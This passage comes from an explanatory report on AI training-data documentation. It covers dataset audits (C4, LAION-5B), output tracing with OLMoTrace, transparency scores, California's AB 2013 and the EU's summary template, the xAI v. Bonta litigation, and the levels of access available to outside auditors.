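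Software can count websites, dates and repeated sentences in a dataset of almost any size, and outside auditors have recovered a good deal of information after the fact, so "too large to document" may also be a little strong. But auditors have to decide what to count. Bender and colleagues make this point about tests for bias, which generally start from categories in American law, such as race and gender, and can miss groups that matter elsewhere.

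### Four levels of disclosure

Developers can disclose training data at four levels of detail. They can name broad categories, such as books and web pages, or list the specific collections and websites they used. They can go further and offer a searchable index of the text, or release the full data. The level of detail affects whether a novelist, for example, can find out if a developer trained its model on her book.

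If the documentation lists only broad categories, a novelist can learn at most that the developer used books. Some descriptions look more precise than they are. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that two collections called Books1 and Books2 each supplied 8 percent of the training mixture for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The names don't help a novelist who cannot find out what the collections contain.

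A named list of sources is useful to a novelist if she can look the sources up. If its only books come from a public library of out-of-copyright works, her recent novel probably isn't among them. If it includes a publishing platform such as Scribd, somebody may have uploaded her novel there, but she still doesn't know whether the developer's copy of the site includes it.

With a searchable index of the training data, an author can look up an unusual sentence from her book. A single match might come from a review that quoted her, but matches for twenty sentences from different chapters would be strong evidence that the developer had the whole text. Finding nothing is less conclusive, since one scanning error can make an exact search miss a sentence.

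The full data would show whether the novelist's book was included. A programmer could look for imperfect copies, count them and see which website each came from. Even then the novelist would not know how much the model had learned from her book, or whether the developer had broken the law by using it.

Other people consult the same disclosures for different reasons. Researchers who measure models with standard tests may check whether the test questions were in the training data, because a good score means less if they were. Individuals may want to know whether a developer has their address or photograph. A user who gets a strange reply, as Lemoine did, may want to know where it came from.

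| Level of disclosure | Leaked test questions | Personal data | A strange output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Grounds for suspicion, since many tests are on the web | Whether the developer used a risky kind of source, such as social media | A rough explanation, as with LaMDA and forum dialogue |
| Named sources | Whether the data include a site from which a test's authors took their material | Whether the data include a site that the person has used | Which sources cover the subject |
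| Searchable index | Whether a particular question appears word for word | Whether a particular name or address appears | Which documents contain the same phrase |
| Full data | How much of each test leaked, and whether the answers did too | How many people the data expose, and what the filters missed | Paraphrases as well as exact matches, and the material for an experiment on what caused the output |

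More disclosure can harm the people in the data. An index that lets someone search for her own address also lets strangers search for it. LAION gave people a tool to find their pictures in its dataset and would remove a link on request, but the picture stayed online until the website hosting it took it down.

This is one reason to ask for less than full release. In remarks for an American government advisory panel, Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* proposes a minimum standard similar to the named list. Developers would state which datasets they used, each one's size and purpose, and where and on what terms they obtained the underlying material. Hugging Face accepts that this would not be enough for full accountability, but argues that researchers, journalists and regulators would at least know where to begin.

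### The audit of C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered web crawl that Google listed among LaMDA's sources. Its creators had published programs for rebuilding it but not the data itself, and running the programs cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues, including Mitchell, put a copy online with a temporary search index. They then examined the text in C4 and the text the filters had removed.

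A count of tokens by website showed that the largest single source was Google's patent search site, which few people would guess from a phrase like "web text". More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many were probably machine translations. Judging by server location, 51 percent of the pages came from the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States.

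Dodge and colleagues looked for leaked test questions by searching C4 for exact copies of items from well-known tests, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. In five tests that require a model to write a summary or description, between 2 and 25 percent of the reference answers were in C4. A model trained on C4 could score well on those items by repeating the answers from memory.

C4's creators had discarded every page that contained any word on a list of about 400 "bad" words, originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. The filter removed about 30 million documents. In their audit, Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 of these by vocabulary and found that only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

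The auditors also used a program that guesses a document's dialect. By its estimates, the filter had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent in white-aligned English. The program learned its categories from American tweets and census data, so the figures are rough, but the gap is very wide. Anyone could have learned from a description of C4 that the filter existed, but the auditors needed the discarded pages to find out whose writing it had removed. A developer that releases only its finished dataset does not provide those pages.

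Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop filtering web text with lists of banned words, but developers were free to ignore the advice. Two years later, *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a language model for finance, cites the audit's finding about patents and reports drawing 19.48 percent of the model's training data from C4. The choice was defensible because patents are not harmful and the developers knew from the audit what they were getting.

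### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2023, someone who suspected that LAION-5B contained illegal images approached the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, after failing to get anyone to act. Its chief technologist, David Thiel, started work that September. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports his findings on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset.

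The researchers could not lawfully search for abuse images themselves, so Thiel devised a method that didn't require them to view any. He explained it to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION had already scored each image for how likely it was to be explicit. Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.

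Thiel then searched the dataset for images whose content resembled the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. He used a program from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to pick out likely images that were not yet in any database. Finally, he compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's files with those held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives reports of such material.

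Thiel found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30 percent of the links he checked were dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on others he could not examine. He guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

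LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months, but that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before the report. It said earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version. LAION (2024) describes checking the dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. LAION calls this number an upper bound, but it covers only material those organisations already knew about.

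Repairing the dataset was also awkward, because a public list of the deleted links would have helped people find abuse images. LAION therefore deleted those links together with tens of millions of others. It also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, and Thiel thought that people had probably built thousands of further models on version 1.5 alone. In his report, he urged companies to stop distributing such models where feasible. In 2024 Runway, one of the companies involved, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024), but nobody could recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

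LAION's datasheet warned that putting a model into production with the data as it stood was "neither safe nor responsible". It also recorded that a conference's ethics reviewers had found no serious issues. Its answers on offensive and sensitive content did not mention child abuse images, although 404 Media found public chat messages in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility in 2021. Stability AI, which helped pay for the dataset, released Stable Diffusion despite the datasheet's warning. The abuse images came to light only because Thiel could examine the dataset itself.

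Closed datasets can also contain child sexual abuse material. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for its models, removed them before training and notified NCMEC. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, there were about 380,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, all matching known images of real victims.

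Amazon's internal check worked better than LAION's openness in one respect, because the company found the images before training any model on them. But Amazon did not disclose where it had obtained them. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information to make its reports actionable. Child-safety officials said the missing information could hinder the police in finding offenders and protecting victims. A record of sources, among the first items in a datasheet, would have given investigators somewhere to look.

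### Tracing an output with OLMoTrace

By 2025 people could do something close to the tracing Mitchell had asked for, at least with models whose developers publish everything. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. For each reply, the tool searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) on which the institute trained a model, which takes about four and a half seconds.

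The tool is this fast because its developers sorted the training text in advance. They listed every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it, a structure called a suffix array. The program can then look up a phrase as a person uses a dictionary, by opening the list in the middle, checking whether the phrase falls before or after that point, and continuing in the half where it belongs. For a text of N tokens, this takes about log₂ N steps, or roughly 40 for the OLMo data. If the exact phrase isn't there, the search ends between the two entries that would surround it alphabetically, and one of them shares the longest opening with the phrase that exists anywhere in the text. A single search therefore finds the longest match that starts at a given word in a reply. Searching from each of the reply's L tokens takes time proportional to L × log N.

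The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the reply that also appear verbatim in the training data. A run may not cross the end of a sentence or split a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs. The program gives each run of n tokens the score p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ), where p(t) is the share of the training data that consists of token t. Long runs of rare words score lowest, and the program keeps the lowest-scoring ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
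3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the user's question and the whole reply.

In one demonstration, OLMo produced a sentence linking Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, and the user could open the web pages that contained the same words. Liu and colleagues had another AI model grade the relevance of the matching documents, after finding that its grades mostly agreed with a human expert's. It rated only 55 percent of the top five documents as relevant.

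A training document that matches a model's output did not necessarily cause that output, and the match is not evidence that the output is true. If Google had offered a tool for finding such matches in 2022, Lemoine might have found a particular forum post that matched LaMDA's sentence about being turned off. LaMDA could well have produced the sentence without that post, since many other people have written about the fear of death in similar words. To show that the post mattered, Google would have had to retrain the model without it and compare the results.

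Retraining a large model to explain one sentence would be far too expensive, so researchers try to estimate how the training data influenced it instead. *TRAK* (2023) presents one such method. To test it, the researchers trained an existing model further on a known set of documents and selected the facts it got right only after that training, so they knew each fact's source was in the set. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, an older method of this kind, too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

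A failed search doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from a source, either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. The novelist would have the same trouble if a model reproduced her plot with different characters.

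Tracing may also explain the less important part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the words that matched training text, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision. The decision's share was bound to be small because a decision takes only a few words, but a user who wanted to know why the model had judged an act wrong would still find hardly any sources for that decision, though they would find sources for the model's phrasing.

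### From data to behaviour

Training-data documentation is a poor predictor of what a model will do. Dodge and colleagues tried to connect C4 to the behaviour of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that other researchers had fine-tuned from a model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 multiple-choice questions that forced it to choose between people from two ethnic groups, for example by asking which of them was a bad driver. Its answers were biased in favour of Jewish people and against Arab people. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab".

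The text and the answers are biased in the same direction, but Dodge and colleagues stress that they did not show that one caused the other. Someone who had seen only the word counts might have guessed the direction of the bias, but not how strong it would be or whether fine-tuning would remove it. Thiel is similarly cautious about causation in his report on LAION-5B, because an image generator can combine what it learns about children with what it learns about sex even if its training data contain no abuse images.

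Later stages of training make prediction even harder. The final stage for the largest OLMo model used 1.6 billion of its 4.6 trillion tokens, or about one in 2,900, so it would barely show up in a summary that ranks sources by size. Yet when OLMo solved a math competition problem, OLMoTrace found one of its calculations word for word in the data from that stage.

Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. C4's machine-translated patents were an early, accidental example. If a developer uses an older model to write training material for a new one, it may document that material only as "synthetic data", but a reader would also need to know what the older model was trained on. A model trained on the novelist's book could pass on her plot in paraphrase, and neither a list of sources nor a search for her sentences would reveal it.

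### Checking a summary against the data

Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains. A reader who has only a summary can check it for contradictions and test the model for information it should not have, but is unlikely to discover what the summary leaves out. For instance, nobody outside Google can confirm that half of LaMDA's pre-training data came from public forums.

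A developer's summary of its training data can mislead even when the developer is honest. C4's creators described their word filter accurately but may not have known whose English it removed. LAION's team inspected samples by hand and computed statistics, but its filters still let illegal images through. Outsiders corrected both accounts because they had access to the data. When LAION and Thiel disagreed about the number of illegal images, each could explain how they had counted.

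Some laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a regulator who receives only the summary cannot check it any better than other readers can. An inspector with confidential access to the data could check the summary without exposing private information or trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

### Documentation for systems involved in incidents

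Worth and colleagues, most of them at the British Open Data Institute, looked for documentation of systems that had already caused trouble, which is when people most need it. They searched a public database of AI incidents and selected 135 from between January 2022 and March 2024 whose reports mentioned data. Removing duplicates and unclear cases left 54 systems, including LaMDA 2.

The model involved could not be identified for 29 of the 54 systems, including seven self-driving systems, five facial-recognition systems and five that recommend or rank content. This number partly reflects the search method, which suited chatbots and image generators better than these products, where several models often work together. Even so, someone trying to find out what went wrong cannot look up a model's training data without knowing which model it is.

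Worth and colleagues scored the other 25 models on ten kinds of information about their data, giving credit for partial answers. The average score was two out of ten, and nine models scored zero. One researcher scored the models from public documents and did not ask the companies to correct mistakes, so the researcher may have missed some information. Developers gave some account of how they had selected or filtered the data for ten models, and of where the data came from for six. None of the models had information about data licences. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, was the only model for which Worth and colleagues could find out whether the training data included copyrighted work.

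## How much developers disclose, and what the law requires

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run it since 2023. They give companies a chance to check their scores, which Worth and colleagues did not ask companies to do.

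### How the index scores companies

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. For each indicator, the researchers publish a definition, the standard an answer must meet, and an example of a good answer. To earn the point for data size, a company must give a figure such as 4 trillion tokens, precise to one significant digit.

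For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), researchers ask each company for a report on all 100 items, score it and discuss the scores with the company. If a company sends nothing, the researchers compile a report from its public documents. They award points for disclosure and do not inspect training data to check whether answers are true.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tied for last place with the image generator Midjourney at 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses,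 whose lawyers may want to know where a model's data came from before they buy.

Companies have scored poorly on training data in all three editions. Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily lead to a high overall score. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, yet they scored 32 and 26. No company adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

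The 17-point drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. They added some and made others stricter, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. The set of companies changed too. Only nine appear in both editions, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all scored badly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

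Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so part of the drop in scores probably reflects missing reports. Even so, having fewer companies submit reports weakens accountability in Bovens's sense.

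However, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025. Under the same new indicators, Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter questions alone are unlikely to explain such different results.

### OpenAI's answers, item by item

OpenAI submitted a report in 2025 on its models o3 and o4-mini. The first 20 items in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* concern data, and OpenAI earned one point out of 20 on them. For 15 of these items, the entire answer is "Not disclosed". These 15 include the size of the training data, the share of each language, the main sources of licensed data, the pay and location of the people who wrote or labelled examples, and whether anyone outside the company had access to the data. Google had published a word count and a rough language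 breakdown for LaMDA three years earlier.

OpenAI answered four other items but earned no points for them. On how it processes data, it wrote that its pipeline includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", which almost any developer could truthfully write. The example answer for that item lists six steps in order, including the removal of duplicates, child sexual abuse material and leaked test questions. With that detail, a reader could ask how each step works and what it misses, as the auditors of C4 did with its word filter.

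The single point was for web crawling. OpenAI named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained that website owners can block it with an instruction in a file called robots.txt. This disclosure is useful because website owners can act on it.

### California's AB 2013

OpenAI could leave the index's questions unanswered because the index is voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers to post documentation of their training data on their websites. The law applies to generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that Californians can use, free or paid. A developer must post the documentation before each new release or substantial modification.

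Under *Civil Code section 3110* (Public.Law), developers include individuals, companies and state or local agencies that build a system for the public or substantially modify one. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so the law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the duty can apply to companies that only adapt someone else's model. Small companies are not exempt. The law exempts only three kinds of system (FindLaw): those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is flying aircraft in the national airspace, and those built for defence or national security and available only to a federal body.

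The law requires a "high-level summary" that covers 12 subjects. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses them in a few paragraphs for all of the company's systems together.

| What the summary must cover | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, information from users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
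| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
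| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Some data comes through partnerships |
| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| 9. Cleaning and processing, and the reasons for it | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information |
| 10. Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
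| 11. Dates of first use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Used |

OpenAI mentions nearly every subject but names no datasets. It also uses the vague word "may" in its answers on copyright and personal information, although the law requires developers to state whether the datasets include such material.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is better organised. It covers each statutory subject under a numbered heading, so a reader can quickly spot a missing answer. But the answers are hardly more specific. Under "Sources and Owners of Datasets", Inflection lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" and names no owner. xAI has also posted a summary with similarly broad groups, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

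It is unclear whether summaries like these satisfy the law. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", which legislators weakened to a "high-level summary". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that a single summary of all a developer's datasets may still fall short of the law's text and purpose, because it need not show who supplied which dataset.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so to enforce it the state would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule. But *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), written in the law's first month in force, reports that the attorney general had neither issued guidance on how much detail developers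 must disclose nor started any enforcement.

### The European Union's template

The European Union's AI Act limits developers' freedom to choose what they disclose. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to use a standard form to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. According to the Act's introductory text, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights. It should be broad in scope without being technically detailed, and should respect trade secrets.

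The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers state the amount of text, images, audio and video in wide ranges. They also describe each kind of source: public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The last part covers how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

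OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a single model in seven pages and is more informative than the company's California summary. OpenAI selected the top range for all four kinds of data, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a million hours of video. It named one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and said it used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings. It also named three of its older models that had generated synthetic data, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This partly addresses the problem of labelling material only as "synthetic data", although OpenAI also used other models, some from third parties, that it did not name.

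The form has a space for the most relevant domain names crawled (web addresses such as wikipedia.org). OpenAI instead entered types of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "document-hosting and sharing services". Google (2026) did the same for Gemini, entering "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Both answers are at the lowest of the four levels of disclosure, although the space is meant for the second.

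OpenAI's two summaries are also hard to reconcile. In California, it says it began collecting data in about 2018. In Europe, it says it collected crawled data from March 2013 to May 2026, a period that begins before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the use of older pages that somebody else had crawled, but OpenAI gives none in either summary.

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027, and Maynard, who compared early filings, attributes many of the gaps to this timetable. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, which the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin published to mark that date, found that no provider had named the websites it crawled and that some, including Mistral, had not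 identified their crawlers. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not reveal which domains the company had scraped.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also grades the summaries, giving ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5 a C and a D+, and Microsoft's Phi-4 a D and an F. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra summary a month after the Commission's powers began and still left out the domain names, despite the threat of a fine. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine over a summary by early December 2026.

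### Trade secrets and xAI v. Bonta

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before developers had to comply with AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The case has become the main test of whether American governments can make AI companies describe their data at all.

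A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive application to 2022 could help xAI, because a company that built a model before the law existed had more reason to expect it could keep its data secret.

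xAI has difficulty naming a secret that a high-level summary would expose. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own summaries without apparent harm. PPC Land reports that Judge Jesus Bernal, who heard the case in federal district court, found xAI's claim too abstract.

In Europe, the advocacy group Open Future (2024) argued more broadly that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. Legislators can also protect trade secrets without giving up disclosure. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and other laws could have developers send the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence.

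The trade-secret objection gets stronger as a law demands more detail. A rival learns nothing from the phrase "publicly available data", but a ranked list of 10,000 websites, with the share of training text from each, might save it months of experiments. That list would also be the most useful to an outside researcher. IBM's score of 95 suggests a company can disclose far more than OpenAI does and stay in business, though a developer with a leading model could reply that IBM has less to lose.

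### Compelled speech

xAI's other main argument is that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, but courts protect some speech less than others. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, a state must show a compelling interest and a law that fits it closely. For commercial speech, courts often use an intermediate test from a case called *Central Hudson*, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A third test, from *Zauderer*, is the easiest for a state to pass. It covers disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

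xAI contends that California wants to expose supposed bias in training data and so influence the opinions expressed in Grok's output. Judge Bernal found nothing in the law's wording to support this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his order of 4 March, which refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He reasoned that the required summaries give consumers facts about a product. For example, knowing whether a developer had used certain medical data might help a customer judge whether the model was reliable for a medical purpose.

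The ruling was a limited victory for California. Bernal applied the intermediate test, although he was inclined to think the summaries would also meet the *Zauderer* standard. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood, and that further evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions. He also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, because the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

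xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a brief in May 2026 it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law covers "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against governments, took the state's side. In its brief, which Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises, it argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public.

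The choice of test could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which require developers to publish safety information. Even the intermediate test would make such laws easier to challenge and delay. Supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer that they expected xAI to lose, but thought the possible damage was serious enough to organise against.

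The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the law's list of 12 subjects is expressly incomplete. The court had not ruled as of 28 November, according to Popular AI. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, since Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime, including for xAI.

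### Copyright claims and AB 412

Developers also have reason to be vague because a detailed summary could help someone sue them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. That December a lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training dataset. He pointed to the company's voluntary agreements with publishers such as the Associated Press, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

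The risk of lawsuits is a weak argument against disclosure. A developer that names a book it used lawfully may face an expensive lawsuit but should not lose. If the use was unlawful, secrecy protects the developer from a valid claim. American courts have not settled which uses are lawful. Some have treated training as fair use, an exception to copyright, and others are still considering the question.

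California legislators have also considered a more demanding bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. In an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill's author complained that developers often use such works without crediting or paying their owners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Its article *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), published on Techdirt, argues that developers could not comply.

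The EFF bases its case on how copyright registration works. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works that a developer could check its data against. Software companies can register code without showing it to the public. On an ordinary web page, one picture may be registered, another free to share and a third in the public domain, and a forum user may post a poem without saying who wrote it. Large companies could hire lawyers to sort this out, but a volunteer who adapts an open model could not. The EFF adds that copyright owners can already sue and often do.

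These are good reasons not to require a complete list of copyrighted works, but weaker reasons not to require developers to answer a question about one work. Our novelist knows that she owns her book and can supply a copy, so the developer would only have to search for it. The April 2026 version of AB 412, in AGORA's *California AB 412 (Use of copyrighted material in Generative AI)*, defines an "approximate content fingerprint" as an abstract representation of a piece of content. Software could compare such fingerprints with a developer's data much as PhotoDNA compares images. Answering millions of requests would still cost money, though, and a small developer might not have kept its data in searchable form. In June 2026 the bill was before the California Senate.

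### What a forum can do with a summary

The existing summaries would disappoint the customer in Judge Bernal's example. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI trained its models on medical data cannot find out from its California summary or from its longer European summary for GPT-6 Astra. Developers could write summaries that answer such questions, and Bernal assumes that they will, but OpenAI's interpretation of AB 2013 gives consumers little to compare.

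Copyright holders do slightly better under the European rules. A website owner can learn the name of OpenAI's crawler and block it, which protects future work. OpenAI also named Common Crawl, so the owner can look there for copies of older pages. But Common Crawl publishes new collections regularly, and OpenAI did not specify which ones it used, so finding a page there would not prove that GPT-6 Astra's training data included it.

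Regulators can do the most with a summary because they can act on what it omits. Without seeing any training data, the Commission can tell that OpenAI and Google described types of website instead of giving the domain names the form asks for, and that Mistral failed to identify a crawler. California could also challenge OpenAI for saying that its data "may" include personal information.

In a lawsuit, a court can also demand the information needed to check a developer's answers. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that at a hearing in September 2026, the judge told Meta's lawyer that so short a list "seems rather fanciful to me". Readers of a public summary may have the same suspicion, but they cannot make the company's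 lawyer explain it in court.

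## What outside experts can learn at each level of access

How much an outside expert can learn about an AI system depends on what the company lets her use. A judge can make a company explain a suspicious answer, but someone still has to examine the system to learn whether the explanation is true. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. It also describes grey-box access, which gives an evaluator a partial view of a model's internals.

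Suppose a company sells a program, built on a language model, that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company says the program does not discriminate between men and women. New York City already requires outsiders to check claims like this one through bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the program pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and compare how often it recommends each. If it recommends the women less often, it is discriminating. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the errors of commercial face-analysis systems with only this level of access.

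If the men and women do equally well, she has learned much less. The program may ignore names but mark down a career break or a degree from a women's college, and she has to guess what to test for. An application with only 20 features, each either present or absent, has more than a million possible versions. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions.

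Asking the program for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they made them. The evaluator also can't test the parts of the system separately. For example, the company may have added a filter that evens out a biased model's recommendations, and the bias would return if an employer switched the filter off. If the company knows her test questions, it can correct the program's answers to only those questions.

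Google defended this kind of testing in 2021 while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. It argued that some other method, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. The argument has some force against reading source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned, but less against examining the model's weights and activations.

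### White-box access

An evaluator with white-box access can search for failures much more efficiently. She can compute a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each part of the input would alter the output, and use it to find the changes that affect the output most. This works best on images. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so researchers have had to develop workarounds for language models.

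She can also look for information about sex inside the hiring model. She would remove names and other obvious clues from a set of applications, run them through the model, and train a small program called a probe to guess each applicant's sex from the model's activations. If no probe does better than chance, the model probably has no such information to act on, which supports the company's claim better than matched pairs could. If a probe succeeds, the model may still not use the information, so she would have to suppress it inside the model and see whether the recommendations changed.

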